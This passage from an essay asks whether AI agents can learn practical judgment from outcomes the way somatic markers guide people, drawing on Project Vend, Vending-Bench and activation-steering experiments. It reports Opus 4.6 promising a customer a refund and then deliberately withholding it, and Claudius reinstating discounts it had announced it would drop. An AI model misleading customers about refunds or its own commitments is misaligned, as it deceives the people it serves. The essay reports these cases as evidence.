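The other part is a language model such as GPT-4o, which plays the whole game under instructions to behave in a certain way. The researchers average its choices over all the rounds, which turns them into a fixed preference for some decks over others. The agent then scores each deck by combining the two parts:

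score = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × language model's preference

The weight ω is normally 0.25. Suppose the learned value is 5 for deck B, which hasn't yet produced its big penalty, and 0 for deck D. The language model has instructions to avoid B, so its preference is −6 for B and +6 for D. Deck B then scores 2.25 and deck D scores 1.5, so the agent still leans towards B, the losing deck. If ω were 0.4, D would score 2.4 and B only 0.6. The language model's advice can therefore outweigh a high learned value, but only if ω is large enough.

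When the researchers told the language model to have no preference, the agent behaved much like the learner alone. When they told it which decks were good, the simulated players chose better, especially those based on drug users. Neither result is surprising, because an equal preference for every deck changes nothing, and in the second case the researchers had given the model the answer.

In this agent, only the value component learns from outcomes. The researchers average the language model's choices, which removes any sign of what it might have learned while playing, so the experiment can't show that a language model needs a separate learner. It does show that a few equations can reproduce much of how people play after wins and losses. The equations have no variable for the state of a body, but their learning rates came from the choices of people, who have bodies.

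### Putting a stored emotion back

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried to build something closer to a somatic marker. Glover argues that other memory systems store what happened but not the emotional state that went with it. Glover worked with Gemma 3 1B, a language model with only about a billion parameters, and a version of Claude helped with the design, analysis and writing.

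To store that state, Glover gave the model a story in which something good or bad happened to "you". Glover used an analysis tool to separate the model's internal activity into thousands of components, then combined the 50 that most distinguished this story from the others into an emotion vector. When the model was later given a similar situation, a program added the vector to the model's activity. This fairly directly imitates how a marker returns in Damasio's account.

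In the first experiment, the model received three frightening stories set in an abandoned warehouse district and three pleasant ones set in a sunny market. In one of the frightening stories, a rotten floor gave way. The model then continued new scenes that resembled these settings to varying degrees. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening each continuation was, from 1 to 10, without knowing how Glover had produced it.

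For a quiet street after dark, the average rating was 3.5 with no memory, 4.9 with the vector, 6.6 with a few sentences of text recalling what had happened, and 7.3 with both. The vector didn't raise the rating for a return to the sunny market, so the vector carried some information about which situations were dangerous, but less than the text did.

In the second experiment, the model had to choose between a blue path, on which earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, on which they had arrived safely. It was already strongly biased towards blue, and towards whichever path came first in the question.

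| What the model had | Good choices out of 40 responses |
|---|---|
| No memory | 20% |
| Emotion vector only | 22% |
| Written reminder only | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

The vector alone made almost no difference, but it seemed to make the reminder much more effective. Glover compares the model with only the reminder to a vmPFC patient, and the model with both to a healthy person.

The comparison looks weaker when the two orders of the question are separated. With the blue path first, the reminder alone produced two good choices out of 20, and the reminder with the vector produced 14. Subtracting these from the totals gives the results with the red path first, which were 19 good choices out of 20 for the reminder alone and 18 with the vector added. The vector therefore helped only when the model's preferences for blue and for the first option both worked against the reminder. This is much narrower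 than a general improvement in acting on knowledge, although it seems fair to reply that a marker is meant to overcome an attraction, since healthy players have to overcome the attraction of the $100 cards.

Glover reports no test with a random or non-emotional vector of equal strength. Such a vector might have weakened the model's habits just as well by disturbing its activity, and the reminder could then have determined its choices. The vector Glover used was large, at a fifth of the normal size of the model's activity, compared with a twentieth in the blackmail and coding tests on Claude. It made about half the responses drift into unrelated stories. But the vector alone left good choices at 22%, which counts against this explanation, because a general weakening of the model's habits should have moved them towards 50%.

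Glover also told the model how the journeys had turned out, so its record held reported outcomes rather than the results of its own choices. The experiment tested one very small model, and nobody appears to have repeated it. A larger model might act on the written reminder without help, as the models that beat people at the card game acted on their lists of past results.

### What an agent keeps after training

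In all these experiments, the researchers chose what information to give the model. Learning from outcomes is harder for a working agent. If it recommends a loan in March and the borrower disappears in June, the agent can learn from this only if something connects the two events and stores the result. There are three main ways to do that.

| Method | Where the record is | How it reaches a later choice |
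|---|---|---|
| Notes | In a file the agent writes | The agent reads the file before it acts |
| Retrieved memories | In a store of past events | A program finds similar events and adds them to the prompt |
| Weight updates | In the model itself | The changed weights affect every response |

The simplest way for an agent to record outcomes is to write notes. If it recommends a loan to an acquaintance and the loan fails, it might write "Ask for a contract before recommending a loan to an acquaintance". People can read and correct such a note, which they can't do with a feeling. But the agent first has to notice that the outcome was bad and that its own advice contributed. Other parts of the prompt may also outweigh the note, such as a message from a customer who is in a hurry and doesn't want to discuss contracts.

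Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that notes help. They built three kinds of agent and gave each a list of past results. One chose a card without reasoning first, one reasoned briefly before each choice, and one also kept short notes on strategy and updated them as it played. All three improved over the first 40 rounds, but the agent with notes ended with the highest score and learned at a pace closest to that of people. The list already contained every fact in the notes, so the notes probably helped by turning results into a plan. Damasio thinks a marker does something similar when it reduces a long list of considerations to the rejection of one option.

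An agent that retrieves memories doesn't have to decide in advance what the lesson is. It stores whole episodes and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then converts a new situation in the same way and looks for the episodes with the most similar numbers. The weak point is the measure of similarity. Glover found that a standard measure gave almost the same score, above 0.999, to every pair of situations. An improved version could distinguish a warehouse from a market but had difficulty distinguishing two warehouse scenes. Such an agent might give poor advice about a loan because it treats lending to a charming stranger and lending to a sister as nearly the same event.

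Retraining a model on cases that went well or badly comes closest to Damasio's description, because the past then influences a choice without anybody looking anything up. The updated weights can also affect situations that no note would mention.

Changes made by training on new cases are difficult to inspect and can damage abilities the model already had. Users could also manipulate the model by falsely reporting how its advice turned out. Developers therefore have good reasons to test a change before releasing it, so the model adapts more slowly than a person who becomes wary of the next request for money after a bad experience. But every copy of the model gets the update, so thousands of copies can learn from one copy's mistake, while people can't pass on their somatic markers this way.

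### Running a shop

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up the shop with Anthropic and did the physical work. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It could keep notes, because the full history of the business was too long for it to read at once.

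The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic employees when nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This looks a lot like Elliot's trouble, but Elliot remembered his losses. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the conversation about discounts, or a note about it, was still in the text Claudius was reading when it resumed offering them. Claudius had a memory problem if neither was there, but if it had the information and failed to use it, that is much closer to what happened to Elliot.

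Anthropic suspected that training was another cause, because it had made the model too eager to help. Raters tend to reward a model for giving people what they ask for, and this could lead it to grant customers' requests for discounts. If so, past rewards were guiding Claudius's choices, but it had earned them as an assistant, not as a shopkeeper. A month of losses didn't change its weights, so the effect of those earlier rewards was as strong at the end of the month as at the start.

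In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude ran the business, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also given Claudius better tools, including one that showed what it had paid for each item, and a second agent as its chief executive. The chief executive reduced discounts but approved most requests to treat customers generously. Anthropic attributed more of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

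A checklist like this can make past losses affect later choices, but here people had noticed the losses, worked out why they happened and written the procedure. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the procedures during the same period, so the improvement doesn't show how much Claudius learned from its own mistakes.

A simulation can run the same business many times. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The agent can write notes and search its stored memories. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed badly in some runs. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some became absorbed in an imaginary crisis and rarely recovered. One concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the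 continuing daily fee to the FBI.

These failures didn't cluster around the point where the agent had more history than it could read at once, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. An agent that misunderstands why a delivery hasn't arrived can write the wrong explanation in its notes, then treat it as fact when it reads them the next day.

Later models did much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished a simulated year in a second version of the test with about $8,000 on average, after starting with $500. The previous best was about $5,500. To earn that much, an agent has to stay on task all year and keep track of what sells. But a high final balance could come from learning from its own bad orders or from already knowing how to run a shop, and a model that starts with better judgment has fewer mistakes to learn from.

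Andon Labs also described how Opus 4.6 told a customer that a refund of about $3.50 was on its way, then decided not to send it because every dollar counted. A human shopkeeper who did this might remember the customer's anger, or feel ashamed, long after forgetting the amount. An agent that judges its decisions by its bank balance would record the unpaid refund as a success, unless losing the customer cost it more than the refund in the simulation.

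## Tests that would tell the positions apart

A language model can do well at playing a card game or running a vending machine without having learned from its losses, if it already knew the task or is imitating what careful people write. Imitation could work well until the model meets a problem that nobody has written about.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar difficulty in testing for feeling in an essay in the magazine Aeon (also carried by York University's news site, YFile, 2023). If a person says that being turned off would scare them, that is evidence of fear. The same words from a language model are much weaker evidence, because its training text is full of convincing descriptions of feeling. Andrews and Birch call this the "gaming problem", and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

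Having a body doesn't remove the problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press, but it only converts pressure into an expression modelled on a human one. An octopus hasn't learned from human writing how to look hurt, so if it shows many different signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain.

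Imitation is less of a problem for practical judgment than for pain. A robot that imitates pain may feel nothing, but a system that imitates a careful lender well enough will turn down a bad loan. It is still uncertain where the system's caution comes from, and so whether it will stay cautious in a situation unlike anything in the text it learned from.

### Whether models recognize the experiments

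Questionnaire answers are especially easy to imitate. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that naming a famous experiment in a prompt can be enough to make a language model reproduce its result. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people said which of three lines matched another line after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment. It sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.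 When the prompt named the experiment but replaced the lines with strings of symbols, the rate fell to 39.2%. Two Llama models rarely or never conformed in any condition. The name may also have worked as a hint about what to do.

Other evidence suggests that recognition doesn't explain much. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to identify published experiments from their materials. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open ones 0.11%, and recognition did not seem to affect how closely a model's answers matched people's. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified the Trust Game, a well-known experiment, but still failed to behave like its participants. It is worthwhile to disguise a task, as Li and colleagues did when they turned the decks into treasure chests, but a model can also use general knowledge about risk without recognizing the task.

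*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a model's response its input text could explain. Models from other developers read the same text as the tested model and predict its response. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study in which GPT-4 gave much more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about events such as a military ambush, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three outside models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was producing a likely continuation of the text.

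Correctly forecasting a model's answers doesn't show that it lacks the state, since a model that had the state would give the same answers. But Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that use psychiatric terms for machines or produce comparable states in them, and none had tested and ruled out the possibility that a model trained on text gives such answers without having the state. A useful test needs a situation in which relying on text, on past outcomes or on a body would lead to different choices.

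### Disabling the valuation

Researchers could try to produce Elliot's split between knowing and choosing in a language model. They would look for the parts of its internal activity that predict how well a practical choice will turn out, and switch them off. The model would then answer questions like those Saver gave Elliot, about the consequences of various actions. It would also act, for example by managing a loan fund that can run out of money.

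If a learned valuation functions as a marker, the model should still answer correctly but start to choose badly. Someone who thinks human text supplies the valuation would expect the same result. Someone who thinks judgment requires a living body would expect little change, because on that view the model had no working record to lose and was like Elliot from the start.

Xu and colleagues have come closest to this experiment, although their value neurons predicted correct answers to mathematics problems. They also switched off the same number of neurons chosen for their role in predicting the next word, and the model's score hardly changed. But in one layer, switching off neurons chosen by a standard measure of importance lowered the score from 75.2% to 48.2%. Some of the effect of switching off value neurons could therefore be general damage, which is the main confound in a test of this kind.

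The choices of patients with ventromedial frontal damage give a more detailed pattern to compare a model's choices with. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's, but a patient who preferred A to B and B to C would still prefer A to C. Such damage can even improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied a betting task in which healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one. They found less of this bias in patients with the damage, so a model that got worse at everything would not resemble these patients.

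A model might also keep choosing well because it can work out the best option from the facts. Researchers could check for this by comparing its immediate choices with those it makes after long reasoning.

### Looking for a bias before its explanation

Researchers dispute whether players of the Iowa Gambling Task choose better before they can say why. The dispute depends partly on how researchers question the players, and detailed questions might teach a player what to look for. If the player is a machine, researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of it after every card, questioning the copy, and then discarding it. The original continues playing without having seen the questions.

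A language model that can read a list of past results may be able to explain its preference as soon as it has one. Researchers would therefore remove the list and update the model's weights after each result. They would record when the model starts to prefer the good decks and when a copy of the model can first say which decks are bad. They could also look for an earlier internal signal, such as activity in the value neurons that Xu and colleagues found.

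Defenders of learned reward would expect the bias to appear before the explanation, because training on rewards can change what a model does without giving it a description of the change. If the model relies on valuations from human text, the two should appear at about the same time. Someone who thinks that unconscious warnings require a body would expect no reliable early bias. But it isn't clear that people show an early bias in this game either, so we would learn much only if the model showed one.

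The main confound is that a model may be bad at reporting what it has learned. Schulz and Scheuber note that models predict their own behaviour poorly unless developers train them to do it. A copy's failure to report anything about the decks would be stronger evidence if it could report other simple facts learned through the same kind of training.

### Outcomes that no text describes

Suppose AI agents each run a depot in an invented town and lend tools to strangers. For half of the agents, people who borrow heavy tools after rain rarely return them, while for the other half those people are the most reliable borrowers. Human writing can't favour both rules, so each agent has to learn from what happens to its own tools. After training, each agent starts a new conversation, with no record of earlier loans to read, and decides whether to lend to people it has never met.

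Researchers would compare each agent with what Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, an untrained copy of the same model that reads the agent's training history but doesn't go through the training. If the told copy chooses as well as the agent, going through the training gave the agent no advantage over reading about it. If the copy chooses worse, researchers would need to check that it can use a written history in some other task before they draw any conclusion.

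Another control would receive the same rewards as the agent, but not because of its own choices. Schulz and Scheuber report that they ran a similar experiment with pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If the dependence made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur by chance in only about one in 33,000 experiments. But the experiment had no told copy, so a description might have had the same effect.

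Defenders of learned reward expect the agent to apply its lesson to new borrowers and to do better than the control whose choices didn't matter. If text is enough, the told copy should do as well as the agent once it has read the history. If an artificial body helps, agents should learn more when losing a tool also weakens them. A critic who thinks judgment requires a living body could accept that the agent will learn the rule, but would expect it to do badly with borrowers who only loosely resemble the earlier ones.

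It is hard to be sure that an outcome is new. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that even a minor variation on a familiar task might count as contamination, and that people also rely heavily on earlier exposure when they take tests. Opposite rules prevent the agent from finding the answer in its training text, but it may still have learned from that text that borrowers differ and that it should look for a pattern. That seems fair, since a human shopkeeper would know this too.

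### Changing what an outcome is worth

In an outcome devaluation test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then give it the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, and return it to the lever. A rat that remembers which food the lever brings should press less, while one that has learned only that pressing is good should continue. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that animals typically lose their motivation for the food, but that extensively trained ones often keep responding.

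Monkeys can adjust their choices without becoming ill. In experiments described in *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, monkeys ate one food until they wanted no more of it. They then avoided the objects that covered that food, without any retraining.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) have trouble adjusting their actions when their desires change. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (2017), people learned to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savoury one, then ate as much as they could of one of the foods. Manohar and Akam (2017) explain in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* that six patients with vmPFC damage rated that food as less desirable, just as healthy people did, but chose its key as often as before.

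The machines kept delivering food during the final test, which weakened the experiment. Healthy people could have learned during the test that one key now brought food they didn't want, so the patients' difficulty may have been with new learning. The usual solution is to deliver nothing until the test is over.

Some learning programs fail this test for a simple reason. Suppose the left key brings sweet food 90% of the time, the right key brings savoury food 90% of the time, and the two foods are worth 10 and 8. A program like the deck learner stores a value of about 9 for left and 7.2 for right. If sweet food becomes worthless, the stored 9 doesn't change, and the program keeps pressing left. Another program might store what each key brings and calculate the value when it has to choose:

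value of a key = chance that it brings the food × what the food is worth now

The left key is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so this program switches to the right key without further training.

To test a language model, researchers first have to decide how to change what an outcome is worth to it. One option is to tell the model that the outcome's value has changed. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models that some choices would bring pain or pleasure. Four of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up points in at least one case once the stated intensity passed a certain level. But people have written a great deal about avoiding pain, and the models could have been imitating that writing.

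A stricter test changes the value of an outcome without describing the change to the agent. Schulz and Scheuber suggest setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase of training. If the agent has to maintain its energy, researchers could fill its energy store directly and see whether it stops working for food. They should fill the store above any level the agent reached during training, because the agent may already have learned a separate value for food at a level it has experienced.

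If human text is enough, a model should adjust when it reads about the change. A system that learns from reward may or may not adjust, depending on whether it stores only the value of each action or also what the action brings. If an artificial body is enough, an agent that has one should adjust to its own condition without being told. If a living body is necessary, an artificial system should adjust only if a designer has prepared it for that particular change.

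Associations learned in training are the main confound. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that keys systematically influenced a language-model agent even when they no longer served any purpose. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent could similarly keep collecting a worthless outcome because of associations from its training text, so the outcomes should be invented objects that have none.

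Passing this kind of test also doesn't prove that an agent plans ahead. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an animal could pass by using a stored prediction of what each action leads to. This matters less here, because such a prediction still records what happened as well as how good the outcome was.

### Comparing systems with different histories

The most direct way to compare the positions is to give identical models different histories. Chen and Chen gave their agents different bodies only after the agents had formed their records. In a better design, all the systems would have the same goal, but each would learn under its own conditions from the start.

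The systems could all be copies of one language model that lend tools in the invented town. Each would deal with the same kinds of borrowers and have the same gauge of its own condition. When the gauge falls, systems with a simulated body would be able to check fewer details about each borrower, so a bad loan would make the next decision harder.

| System | How it learns | Effect of losing a tool |
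|---|---|---|
| Text | Reads full accounts of the fixed-reward system's loans | None |
| Fixed reward | Makes its own loans and receives a reward | Lower reward |
| Resettable body | Makes its own loans and receives a reward | Lower reward and a worse condition until the week ends |
| Lasting damage | Makes its own loans and receives a reward | Lower reward and a permanently worse condition |

Researchers might train 30 sets of these four systems, each set with different borrowers, because a thousand answers from one trained system show only how that system turned out. An untrained copy would provide a baseline, and people with lending experience would try the same test problems.

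A system with lasting damage could do badly simply because it can check less, so every system should take the test twice, once in its final condition and once with its condition restored. Damaged systems may also fail early or become too cautious to learn much, so the others in the set should stop training after the same number of loans, and researchers should count the early failures instead of dropping them.

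Losing a tool also reduces a damaged system's reward more in the long run, because it leads to worse decisions later. A defender of learned reward could say that this larger penalty explains any advantage. The design therefore needs another fixed-reward system, whose penalty for losing a tool equals the average total reward the damaged system loses when it loses one. If lasting damage still gives an advantage, the size of the penalty can't explain it.

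The test would include three kinds of unfamiliar problem. The first would involve new borrowers in the same town. The second would involve different decisions, such as choosing a business partner or telling a client about a mistake, with consequences that develop over simulated months. In the third, nobody would tell the system what counts as a bad outcome. For example, a regular customer might stop coming after a rude refusal, and the system would have to notice that something had gone wrong.

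Researchers would measure how far each result fell short of the best available one, and how often a system repeated a mistake after seeing its consequences. They should also count the good opportunities it refused, because a system could avoid losing tools by never lending any. For problems without a clear best answer, experienced people would judge the choices without knowing who had made them. They would also look for cases in which a system harmed a customer to protect its own condition.

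Suppose the text system makes serious mistakes on 30% of the unfamiliar problems, the fixed-reward system on 22%, the one with a resettable body on 21%, and the one with lasting damage on 15%. Learning from a system's own outcomes would then account for eight percentage points of the reduction, a resettable body for one, and lasting damage for six.

These results would count against the view that text is enough, because the text system read about the same loans and did worse. They would also count against learned reward if the system with the larger penalty still made mistakes about 22% of the time. If both systems with bodies did no better than the fixed-reward systems, the case for artificial bodies would be weaker. The case for a living body would be seriously weakened if any of the four systems did as well as experienced people, especially on problems where nobody had specified a bad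 outcome. If people did better than all four, the result would support the living-body view only weakly, since a better artificial system might do as well as people.

The main remaining confound is that all the systems start with a model trained on human writing. If they performed equally well, they might already have learned everything they needed from that writing. Schulz and Scheuber suggest repeating such experiments with models never trained on language, to rule out behaviour that comes from characters in the training text. Those models could try only the simpler problems, though.

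### The predictions compared

These predictions use a version of the living-body view on which the body makes a difference to performance.

| Test | A living body is necessary | Learned reward is enough | Human text is enough | An artificial body is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the valuation | Little change, because the system already chose as Elliot did | Choices get worse but knowledge remains | Choices get worse but knowledge remains | Choices get worse, especially in agents that can suffer damage |
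| Look for a bias before its explanation | No reliable early bias | Bias comes first | Bias and explanation come together | Bias comes first, especially after harm to the agent |
| Use outcomes found in no text | The system learns the rule but applies it badly to new cases | The system applies the lesson to new cases | A copy that reads the history does as well | The system learns more when outcomes affect its condition |
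| Change an outcome's worth | The system adjusts only as its designer prepared it to | The system adjusts if it stored what each action brings | The system adjusts when it reads about the change | The system adjusts to its own condition without being told |
| Compare different histories | People do better than all four systems | Fixed reward does as well as either body | Text does as well as the other three | At least one system with a body does better than fixed reward |

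### What behaviour cannot settle

A system could pass all these tests without feeling anything. Even switching off part of a model shows only what that part does. Andrews and Birch want to find features of a system's computation that show feeling and that the system couldn't have copied from people. They think present theories of consciousness can't identify such features, because those theories rest on evidence from humans and don't establish which features of the human brain are essential. They recommend studying animals such as octopuses and crabs, in which feeling may have evolved independently.

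Failing the tests wouldn't show that a system lacks feeling either. A heavily trained rat may keep pressing a lever for food that made it ill, but few people would conclude that the rat feels nothing.

Whether to give an unfelt record the same name as a human one is partly a decision about words. Damasio already uses one name for covert and felt markers. A critic can answer that even a covert marker belongs to someone who can feel, and no experiment on choices can show whether that should affect the name. The ability to feel may matter to the woman deciding about a second loan. If she asks a friend who once lost her own savings, she may want to talk to someone who knows what that is like, as well as get good advice.
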